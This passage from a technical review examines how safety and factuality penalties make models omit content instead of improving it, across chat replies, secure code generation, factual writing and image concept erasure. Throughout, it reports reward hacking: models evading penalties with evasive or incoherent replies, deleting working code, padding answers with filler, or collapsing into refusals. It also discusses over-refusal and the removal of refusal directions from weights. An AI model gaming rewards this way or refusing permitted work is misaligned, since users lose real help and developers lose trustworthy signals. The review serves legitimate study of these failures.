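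This reply is acceptable if the only aim is to withhold weapon instructions. But it is still a shortcut for avoiding the penalty, and it is worse than a refusal in one respect, because the user can't tell whether the model has declined, misunderstood or malfunctioned. If a suicidal user asked about painkillers and received a cheerful paragraph on headaches, the reply would not reveal a dangerous dose, but it would also fail to give the user a crisis line.

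Other replies were less coherent than the recipe. At the checkpoints the researchers selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the replies to harmful prompts. The rest included replies that redirected the request to a harmless topic, answers that appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and a large share of disrupted text. These checkpoints had kept at least 95% of their original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so a model can score well on such tests while its replies to sensitive prompts are incoherent. The researchers' explanation is that a probe objective does not specify what a good response should look like.

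The starting models were also unlikely to replace harmful replies with refusals, because one no longer refused and the other, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, had never had a moderation mechanism.

The same method produced much better replies when the researchers used it against dishonesty. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, had agreed to write an article claiming that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. After training, it called the claim scientifically unfounded and pointed to the fossil evidence, while still offering to help structure an argument. Its honesty score on a benchmark rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probes, and its answers remained coherent. This model still had the behaviour it needed, which may explain the better replies, but the task, data and probed layers also differed.

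Avoiding harm without refusing has the advantage that it can be harder to undo. Someone with access to a model's parameters can often disable its refusals by removing the internal direction behind them. Removing that direction raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained against refitted probes by no more than 0.07.

A model that already tends to refuse harmful requests can show a different kind of avoidance. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that alter a model's activations while it writes, without any training. On Llama-3.1, which has this tendency, these methods often produced short stock refusals. Even a method designed to steer toward safe content instead of refusals produced them in a substantial share of cases. *ALTSTEER* therefore combines a push toward refusal with a second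 push toward explanation and alternatives, calculated from the difference between refusals with and without an explanation. As the reply gets longer, the first push weakens and the second grows.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic responded to its assistant's evasiveness by showing the model examples of replies that declined without shutting down the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. They had it criticise and rewrite its replies according to written principles.

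One prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant recommended an app it had made up for logging in to the network. Asked to identify anything harmful in that reply, it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Asked to rewrite the reply, it strongly advised against hacking into the wifi, citing the neighbour's privacy and the risk of legal trouble. The researchers repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing at random from 16 principles. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies and helpful answers to ordinary requests.

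In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. Another language model received both replies and a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and gave the probability that each reply was better. The reward model learned to score harmlessness from these AI preferences and helpfulness from human ones. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as before.

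Bai and colleagues describe the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers judged it more harmless than the assistants trained on human labels. But the researchers had changed the instructions for this final comparison, so that when two replies were equally harmless, workers had to prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained the objection. Under these instructions, the score of the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels fell late in its training, and the researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive. The old instructions had probably rewarded evasiveness. Part of the new assistant's advantage therefore comes from a change in what counted as good. That change was the point of the project, but it makes the scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

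The study changed both the demonstrations and the preference labels, so it's also unclear which change removed the evasion. The rewritten replies were already rarely evasive before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that the demonstrations removed much of it. The written criticism seems to have mattered less. In the largest models, asking for a rewrite without a criticism made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores, and many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated.

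The assistant could still learn a shortcut if reinforcement learning went on for too long. It became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly said no and explained why racism is harmful. It then said that it was normal to wonder, assured the user that they were valued exactly as they were, and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more. Some of this would be kind to a suicidal user, but adding it routinely is another way to earn reward without attending to the person, much like the earlier assistant's advice to see a therapist. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation seemed to help, as did making the AI preferences less extreme.

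### Rewarding safety and helpfulness together

OpenAI changed the reward itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Two reward models score each reply. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, can be high for either of two reasons: the reply does what the user asked, or it serves the user's wellbeing and goals in another way, such as a clear explanation and a safe alternative. The reward is

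$$r = h \cdot s$$

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores means a reply must do well on both to earn a high reward. Adding them would give a fully helpful but dangerous answer the same reward as a safe but useless one.

The painkiller example shows how this changes the training signal. For a step of size 1, reinforcement learning changes the logit of reply $i$ on average by $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the model's current average reward. The table uses invented scores to compare a reward for safety alone with the product.

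| Reply | Probability | $s$ | $h$ | Logit change, reward $s$ | Logit change, reward $h \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.60 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.240 | −0.056 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.180 | +0.002 |
| Helpful and safe | 0.08 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.048 | +0.056 |
| Nonsense | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | +0.012 | −0.002 |

When the reward is safety alone, the update is the same as a penalty on the harmful reply, and the refusal benefits most. The supportive reply gains most when the reward is the product, even though that reply is rare. As it becomes more common, the average reward rises above 0.1 and the refusal's logit begins to fall too.

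If a refusal is completely useless, with $h = 0$, the product gives it the same reward as a severe violation, so the reward does not favour the refusal. Rewarding well-explained refusals reduces this problem. The model must also produce safe and helpful replies at least occasionally, or there will be nothing to reward. OpenAI therefore starts with demonstrations from a reasoning model, which is given the policy and either answers fully, gives a safe completion with only general guidance, or declines and suggests alternatives. The model in training learns to reproduce this reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy.

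Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two ways. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The versions differed only in whether safety training used refusals or safe completions. They also compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with the older, refusal-trained o3. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use (where the intent is unclear) and malicious, and graded four replies to each. It graded helpfulness from 1 to 4, only for replies it had judged safe.

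| Prompt | Safety, controlled experiment | Helpfulness, controlled experiment | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1.0 | 10 points higher |

GPT-5's safe replies were also more helpful than o3's for all three types of prompt. But the two models differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method. In that experiment, safe completions made the model safer on the ambiguous requests without a loss elsewhere, except for a small increase in unsafe replies to malicious requests about illicit activity.

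Replacing "I can't help with that" with a refusal that suggests something else can account for the whole of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety advice 2, and concrete alternatives 3. That change could matter a great deal to a suicidal user, but hardly at all to someone asking how to steal a car. Over-refusal would show up on the benign prompts, where the gain was small.

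The method also made the remaining failures less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 43% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, the two versions were equally safe, and the one trained with safe completions scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Some of these prompts only looked dangerous, but the reported average doesn't separate them from the rest.

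People who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic grades. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe and 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's in 30%, with the rest tied.

o3's responses to a request about fireworks show the help that is lost when a model refuses. The user asked for the current, wiring and battery details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. o3 worked out the values and recommended components when the wording sounded like an engineering exercise, but replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," when it sounded slightly more suspicious.

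GPT-5 declined to give any values in response to the neutral wording, on the grounds that they could enable harmful or unsafe use. For someone preparing a licensed display, it recommended following the safety codes, working under a licensed pyrotechnician, getting the figures from the manufacturer's data sheet and using a certified firing system. It also offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers, or a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. A professional could continue from there after some delay, but a student with a physics problem would still have no answer, so for the student the safe completion is a polite over-refusal.

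## Omission in code and factual writing

Omission is easier to measure in generated code and factual writing than in chat. Unit tests can show whether a program still works as intended, and fact-checking software can count the correct and false claims in an answer. Most of this evidence applies to harmful content only by analogy. Insecure code is the exception, because a program that attackers can exploit is itself a harmful output.

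### Secure programs that no longer work

Researchers have usually measured security and function on separate sets of tasks. They use a scanner to look for known kinds of vulnerability in source code written for security-related prompts, and they run unit tests on programs written for simpler exercises. A function that does nothing therefore passes the scan without being tested for whether it works.

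Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested the same programs for both functionality and security. They used about 2,300 Python tasks with unit tests and counted a program as secure only if none of three scanners found a vulnerability.

Dai and colleagues compared four methods. SafeCoder and SVEN train on examples of both secure and vulnerable code. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model itself, while SVEN learns a prefix that steers it, which they also count as a change to the weights. CodeGuard+ leaves the weights alone, adds security advice to the prompt and changes the rule for picking each token. PromSec only revises the prompt. A scanner checks the model's code, a separate network edits any vulnerable code, and the language model turns the edited code into a new prompt, until the scanner finds no vulnerabilities. PromSec's results therefore show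 the effects of searching for output that passes a scan, and are only indirect evidence about training with penalties.

For one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the researchers read every program that went from working but insecure to secure but broken after a method was applied. The programs came from BigCodeBench, the set of 1,140 tasks that already had unit tests.

| Method | What it changes | Insecure working programs that became secure but broken | Share of these with the vulnerable code simply removed |
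|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Weights | 69 (47%) | 75% |
| SafeCoder | Weights | 20 (14%) | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | Token choice and prompt | 31 (21%) | 68% |
| PromSec | Prompt | 63 (43%) | 92% |

The 92% for PromSec is a share of the 63 programs that stopped working (58 of them), not of everything it produced. Most of the other failures were unrelated code, incomplete code or gibberish such as "task task task", though in a quarter of SafeCoder's cases the scanners had missed a vulnerability. One task was to write a function that fills a set of files with random numbers. The original program worked but let an outsider choose where it wrote. CodeGuard+'s version contained only the import lines and the function declaration, and it passed every security check.

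The methods also broke many programs that were already secure and working. PromSec left 70% of these secure but broken, and SafeCoder 28%. With a different model, CodeLlama, SafeCoder did worse, at 73% compared with 56% for PromSec. So the problem isn't limited to revising prompts, and including secure examples in the training data did not prevent it. Some of the damage may not come from avoidance, since Dai and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning can lower the general quality of a model's code.

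Measuring security and functionality together reverses some apparent gains. With PromSec, the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs that passed the scanner Bandit rose from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all their unit tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that were both secure and fully working fell from 32% to 24%. Only CodeGuard+ improved the combined share on any open model, and it had the advantage of information about which vulnerabilities the scanners had found in the base model's code.

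Two studies support the main finding. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, retested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on another benchmark and found that 37% to 60% of the outputs that counted as secure did not work. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, rebuilt PromSec and compared it with other methods that don't change the model's weights. This wasn't a strict replication, because they had to train PromSec's editing network themselves. On 73 tasks whose solutions usually trigger scanner alerts, PromSec lowered the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's programs with an alert from 74% to 40%, but it also lowered the share that worked from 73% to 1.4%.

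### When the scanner contradicts the task

Lunghi and colleagues also tested their own method, Steering. When the scanner raises an alert, Steering stops the model and deletes the code from the flagged line onwards. It then adds the alert to the prompt, with a recommendation and an instruction to follow it only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

In one benchmark, models had to write a web server that other machines could reach, but the scanner had a rule against the setting that allowed this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. A server that nobody can reach is hard to attack but doesn't do its job, much as an assistant that refuses to tell a nurse anything about painkillers is safe but unhelpful. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of servers that fell to test exploits dropped from 32% to 22%, while the share that worked dropped from 66% to 48%.

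Steering did produce real repairs when the model was capable enough. On the 73 scanner-prone tasks, it raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. However, asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without a scanner reached 63.5%. Neither of the two Qwen2.5 models improved significantly.

The difference was largest when a repair meant restructuring the program. One rule flags `eval`, a Python function that runs any text it receives as code. The alert identifies what to remove, but the model still has to write a replacement. After an alert under this rule, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced a working, secure program 64% of the time and never broke one that had worked. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 3% of the time and broke the program 37% of the time.

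### Why a penalty on false claims rewards saying less

Suppose one answer about a drug makes ten claims, three of them false, and another makes two claims, both true. A penalty of one point per false claim gives the first answer −3 and the second 0. Precision, the share of claims that are correct, also favours the second answer, at 100% against 70%. But the first answer contains seven correct claims and the second only two.

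The incentive is general. If an answer has $T$ claims and $F$ of them are correct, adding a claim that has probability $q$ of being correct raises the expected precision exactly when

$$\frac{F+q}{T+1} > \frac{F}{T}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{F}{T}$$

A model can therefore raise its precision by deleting the claims it is least sure of, or by adding claims that are almost certainly true. Adding twenty obviously true statements to the ten-claim answer would raise its precision to 90% without correcting any of its three errors. If one of those errors is in the maximum dose, the longer answer is as dangerous as the original.

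Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe both failures in *Baichuan-M3*, a report on a medical language model. They call the padding "redundancy-induced dilution" and the retreat into short, cautious answers "penalty-induced conservatism". To limit dilution, they group claims with the same meaning and count each group once, giving more weight to claims that closely match a sentence in the answer. This stops a model from gaining by rewording one safe fact, but the model could still dilute the penalty by adding a series of different safe facts.

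Against conservatism, they apply the penalty only when the answer is already good. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(R_{\text{task}})\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.20}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ scores the medical quality of the answer from 0 to 1, and $R_{\text{fact}}$ is minus the weighted share of claims that a search-based checker could not support. An answer with a task score below 0.75 receives almost no penalty, and one above 0.95 receives nearly all of it. The model can thus attempt difficult answers while it is still bad at them.

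As a side effect, the gate can reward a worse answer more than a better one. If 30% of the claims are unsupported, an answer with a task score of 0.80 earns 0.78, while one with a score of 0.95 earns only 0.65. This reversal can't happen when the unsupported share is below 8%, which is close to the model's average before this training, so it probably affected only answers with an unusually high share of unsupported claims.

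In the developers' own tests, the training cut the share of claims the checker refuted from 4.7% to 2.5%, and the share it could not settle from 3.6% to 2.1%. The score on HealthBench, a broad test of medical answers, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1, which suggests that the improvement did not come mainly from saying less. Dou and colleagues also compared the model's claims with its apparent internal knowledge, and concluded that training kept the model closer to that knowledge and did not teach it new facts. It is good for a model to omit claims it has no grounds for, but not claims it could have got right.

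### Precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, the reward has a separate term for each way of cheating:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is roughly the precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of correct claims. The third adds a bonus of $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer $y$ above a reference answer from the base model. A reply in the wrong format gets −1.

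Scored on precision alone, the ten-claim answer about the drug gets 0.64 and the two-claim answer gets 0.67. Setting $\lambda$, the weight on the detail term, to 0.1 raises the ten-claim answer to 0.84 and the two-claim answer to 0.78, but the answer with twenty added statements scores 1.20. The detail term reduces the incentive to omit claims but increases the incentive to pad. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of padding in early training. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

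They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the terms. The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
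| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision and made more correct claims than most of the others, yet GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. The researchers found that it had added general statements that had little to do with the question. For their main model, they used precision and relevance and set the weight on detail to zero.

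In this experiment, the answers lost detail during fine-tuning on demonstrations, before reinforcement learning began. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of correct claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Later reinforcement learning on precision alone did not shorten the answers. Selecting demonstrations by counting errors can therefore teach a model to omit detail, even when no output is penalised.

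### An independent rerun

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five such methods, including Meta's, but could not reproduce any of them in full. When they applied each method to the same base model and ran the same tests, none improved substantially on the base model. Their run of Meta's method used only a tenth of the published amount of training, so it is weak evidence against Meta's results.

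About 36% of the resulting biographies contained what Amatya and colleagues call filler claims, which are true but don't address the prompt, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Filler was about as common with the other methods that gave long answers. Removing irrelevant claims also lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies from 35% to 28%, so the model was already padding its answers before training, and the reward did not discourage this. The relevance bonus may be too small. In the drug example, the ten-claim answer earns 0.74 with a bonus of 0.1, while the padded answer earns 0.87 without it.

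By contrast, another method, FAITH, draws both its reward and its demonstrations from short factual questions, and the model learned to give very short answers to everything. The model's biographies had the highest precision of all, at 37%, but averaged 0.4 correct claims each, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

KnowRL, also designed for short questions, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. An attempt with probability $p$ of being right scores $3p-1$ on average, so answering beats declining only when $p$ is above two-thirds. The runs that skipped initial supervised fine-tuning collapsed into refusing, but so did the runs at the published learning rate, which means that demonstrations alone don't guarantee stability.

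### Measurements that expose omission

A functional test catches deleted code, provided it runs on the same output as the safety check. Dai and colleagues propose a score that combines the two for each program:

$$\text{secure} \times \frac{e^{c}-1}{e-1}$$

Here "secure" is 1 or 0, and $c$ is the share of unit tests that the program passes. An empty function that fails every test scores zero even if its scan is clean. A secure program that passes half its tests scores 0.38. OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies safety by helpfulness for a similar reason.

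The safety check also has to be independent of the signal that guided the model. Lunghi and colleagues found that four scanner-guided methods significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons on the scanner-prone tasks, but the gain was significant in only two when a separate AI judge assessed security. Scanners also miss many vulnerabilities. CodeQL, the scanner most often used in this research, found 2 of the 21 vulnerable programs in a sample that Dai and colleagues checked by hand.

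Evaluations of factual writing need to report precision with the number of correct claims and the share of questions the model declined. FLAME, one of the reproduced methods, raised accuracy from 18% to 22% on the short questions the model answered, but the model declined more of them, and its accuracy over all the short questions did not improve. Precision can also depend heavily on how answers with no claims are scored. On a set of general instructions, FAITH's precision is 10% if these answers count as zero and 78% if they are left out.

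Counting correct claims still rewards padding unless the claims are also checked for relevance. Amatya and colleagues used a language model for this check and compared its labels with those of two human annotators. The model was correct for 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but for only 55% of those it removed. Their figures therefore overstate the amount of filler, and a reward based on the same labels would penalise some useful detail.

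The same checks can apply to a reply to the painkiller request. A functional test could show whether the reply asks what the person has already taken and gives them a way to reach help. A relevance check could show whether it responds to this person's situation.

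## Penalties and replacement targets in image generators

A developer who removes nudity from an image generator also determines, deliberately or not, what the model draws instead. Some methods only train the model to avoid the unwanted content, while others train it to produce a chosen substitute.

Stable Diffusion, the open image generator used in much of this research, is a diffusion model. During training, its developers add random noise to captioned images and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current picture, given the text prompt, and the program removes some of it. After about 50 steps an image remains. To make the image follow the prompt more closely, the program also makes a prediction without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two:

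$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale, often about 7.5.

### Steering away from a concept

The simplest penalty increases the network's prediction error on images of the unwanted concept, much as gradient ascent does for text. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried this as a baseline, capping the error and penalising changes to the weights. With longer training, the model's images turned into noise. The baseline also damaged related concepts more than their own method did. When they used it to remove the film robot R2D2, for example, pictures of a similar robot, BB8, also got worse.

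Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, give the network a definite prediction to aim for. Their method, erased stable diffusion, keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $\epsilon^*$, and minimises

$$\Big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \Big(\epsilon^*(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(x_t, c) - \epsilon^*(x_t)\big]\Big)\Big\|^2$$

where $c$ is now the concept to erase, such as the word "nudity", and $\eta$ sets the strength. The term in square brackets is what the concept adds to the prediction. Training makes the network subtract it instead.

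Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "nudity". The target is −0.1 with $\eta = 1$ and −0.7 with $\eta = 3$. The guidance formula then magnifies the reversal. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 2.45. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, a model edited to match the $\eta = 1$ target gives −2.05.

The objective does not specify what picture the model should produce instead. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", the model sometimes removed the crosses and kept the building. *All but One* (2023) reports that the method tends to replace erased concepts with completely unrelated ones.

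The result also depends on which layers the developer trains. Some layers take the prompt as a direct input, and changing only those mainly affects prompts that name the concept. This worked well for artists' styles, but many prompts that produce nudity never mention it. To remove nudity, Gandikota and colleagues therefore trained the other layers, which affect the output whatever the prompt. When they used those layers to erase Van Gogh's style, other artists' styles changed too.

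They tested nudity erasure on 4,703 prompts known to provoke inappropriate images. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the original model's images and 134 of the edited model's. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained from scratch on filtered data, produced 417 such images. The next table shows how a stronger push affected pictures of ten kinds of object unrelated to nudity, such as golf balls and petrol pumps.

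| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy when a classifier identifies the objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 removed about half of the remaining nudity but did nearly five times as much damage to the objects. A likely reason is that a large $\eta$ sets targets unlike anything the original model would predict for any prompt.

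A broader test did not show the damage at the lowest setting. The researchers generated images for 30,000 everyday captions and calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. FID improved slightly at that setting, from 14.50 to 13.68, perhaps because the real photographs contain no nudity, but worsened to 17.27 at $\eta = 3$. Neither test separately measures the effect on pictures of clothed people in ordinary scenes, such as swimmers on a beach, although nudity erasure seems most likely to affect these pictures.

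Erasing a whole class of objects did more harm to the model's other output. Over ten such experiments, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other nine. Erasing the French horn cut accuracy on the others from 75.8% to 49.4%. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports a similar failure when using erased stable diffusion to stop a model from drawing offensive words. At high learning rates, the model could no longer draw meaningful text of any kind.

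### Training toward a substitute

In Kumari and colleagues' concept ablation method, the developer chooses a substitute for the unwanted concept, called the anchor, and trains the model to treat the unwanted prompt as if it were the anchor prompt. For example, the anchor for Grumpy Cat, a famous internet cat, is "cat".

They generate 1,000 images from 200 prompts about cats, then change "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. With $a$ for the anchor prompt and $c$ for the altered one, the main version of the method minimises

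$$\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, a)] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\,\big\|$$

where $x_t$ is a generated cat picture with noise added, and "sg" means that training treats the first prediction as fixed. The other version pairs the altered prompt directly with the cat picture and trains the network to predict the noise $\epsilon$ that was added:

$$\big\|\,\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\,\big\|$$

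This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration. Both versions also train on the unaltered pairs so that the model can still generate cats in general.

After either kind of training, a request for Grumpy Cat produces an ordinary cat, and a request for olive trees in Van Gogh's style produces an ordinary painting of olive trees. The main version learned faster than the paired-image version and preserved related concepts at least as well. It also reduced the copying of memorised pictures, with the share of near-copies across eight prompts falling from 60.1% to 0.3%.

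Removing Van Gogh still sometimes made pictures in Monet's style worse, and *All but One* criticises the method for affecting nearby concepts. The model could also still paint *The Starry Night* when a prompt gave the title without the artist's name. Taking the training pictures from the unwanted concept instead of the anchor fixed this, but gave slightly worse results for characters and objects.

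There is little evidence on how to choose the substitute. Kumari and colleagues recommend a broader or similar concept. When they removed Grumpy Cat, "British Shorthair" and "Felidae" (the cat family) worked as well as "cat" as substitutes. But their 16 tasks cover characters, styles and memorised images, not nudity, which is harder. A developer could pair each prompt for a nude figure with a clothed person in the same pose and place, but would still need to find the many prompts that produce nudity without asking for it.

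Both methods are now old, but *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses them as baselines. Newer generators often use flow matching, a technique related to diffusion, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in these models as a reward to maximise.

### Human feedback inversion

The word "nudity" may not match what people find objectionable, since a model can produce a provocative picture with little bare skin. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) replaces the word with one learned from human judgements. Five people took less than three hours to give 650 yes-or-no labels to images the model had generated. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and took the 50 images it scored as most harmful. They then searched for an artificial word (a list of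 numbers used in place of those that represent a real word) that makes the model produce such images, and erased it.

The labels are negative-only feedback, and Kim and colleagues argue that a replacement is hard to specify in general. Someone who wants to remove red from a red apple can make the apple green, but "remove red" has no obvious answer without an object. Their objective therefore uses the model's prediction without a prompt:

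$$\big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, v) - \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t)]\,\big\|^2$$

where $v$ is the artificial word. This is close to erased stable diffusion with $\eta = 0$. In the numerical example, the target would be 0.2, so the guidance formula would have no difference to exaggerate. The model learns to ignore the concept instead of drawing its opposite. A slowly updated copy of the model generates the training pictures from $v$, so training concentrates on harmful content that the model can still produce.

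The researchers tested nudity removal on 5,000 images from prompts such as "France body". The table gives the share of these images that an automatic classifier labelled unsafe, and the FID on 10,000 everyday captions, where lower is better.

| Method | Unsafe, erasing the word "nudity" | Unsafe, erasing the learned word | FID, "nudity" | FID, learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | n/a | 16.6 | n/a |
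| Erased stable diffusion, $\eta = 1$ | 11.3% | 2.4% | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| Erased stable diffusion, $\eta = 3$ | 4.4% | 0.8% | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Objective of Kim and colleagues | 2.8% | 0.3% | 17.4 | 17.0 |

Their objective beat the weaker form of steering even without human feedback, and came closer to the original image quality than the stronger form did. Most of the further gain came from the human labels. The unsafe share was 1.74 points higher when the researchers learned the artificial word from random images instead of the highest-scoring ones.

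The learned word lowered the share of unsafe images for eight of the nine removal methods tested, but raised the share of images with exposed body parts for six. The labels may have led those methods to remove provocative images in general while putting less weight on bare skin.

Experiments with artists' styles show more clearly what replaces the erased content. When Kim and colleagues used their objective to erase the words "Vincent van Gogh", 25.5% of the images requested as paintings in his style looked like photographs. When they used the learned word instead, the share was 5.1%, and fewer images kept his style. But when they combined the learned word with erased stable diffusion to remove Leonid Afremov's style, the share of photographs rose from 25.4% to 57.2%. A model can thus lose an artist's style by producing photographs instead of paintings, even when people have labelled the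 style.

### Malformed hands

Hands are harmless but difficult to draw. Earlier image generators often gave them too many fingers or bent them at impossible angles. A developer could penalise badly drawn hands or give the model more information about good ones.

Yang, Gandhi and Turk (2024), in *Annotated Hands for Generative Models*, trained small models only on pictures of hands, adding three channels to the usual red, green and blue. The first showed a skeleton of the hand with a different brightness for each finger, the second marked the segments from palm to fingertip, and the third showed whether it was a left or right hand. The models had to generate all six channels, so they learned where each finger belonged as well as what hands look like.

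With about 10,000 real photographs, the extra channels raised a hand detector's average confidence in the model's images from 0.43 to 0.69. The share of images with confidence of at least 90% rose from 25% to 44%. With computer-generated hands, that share barely changed, and overall image quality fell. The test on real photographs favoured the method somewhat, because the same detector had produced the training annotations. But leaving hands out would not have improved the results, because every training picture contained a hand and an image without one would have received low confidence.

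A penalty from an artifact detector creates the opposite incentive. An artifact is a visible defect such as an extra finger. *DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that existing training data for these detectors came largely from weak generators, whose hands were usually wrong. A detector trained on this data flagged every hand, including correct ones. The existing test data had the same imbalance, so it did not reveal the mistake.

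Suppose a user asks for a pianist, and the detector gives a penalty of 0.9 to any image with visible hands and 0 to any image without them. The generator can reduce its penalty to zero by putting the pianist's hands behind the piano, but learning to draw five fingers doesn't reduce it.

A better detector might give a penalty of 0.9 to a malformed hand and 0.1 to a correct one. If the model draws half its hands correctly, the average penalty for showing a hand is 0.5, and learning to draw them all correctly would lower it to 0.1. Hiding the hands still lowers the penalty to zero, so omission remains the best way to minimise the training loss unless another part of the training rewards the presence of hands.

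To rebalance the detector's data, Wang and colleagues first added real photographs, which contain correct hands and need no labelling. This left a gap between real and generated images, so they used stronger generators to make new images in categories where the detector's confidence was suspiciously high or low. People labelled 2,000 of the hardest cases, and the detector then labelled the easier images, which brought the total to more than a million. On a new benchmark, a measure of false alarms fell from 7.04 to 2.23, while a measure of missed defects stayed almost the same.

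The researchers then trained the image generator to reduce the detector's confidence $C_{ij}$ at each pixel of its own images:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,C_{ij} \;+\; \gamma\,L_{\text{real}}$$

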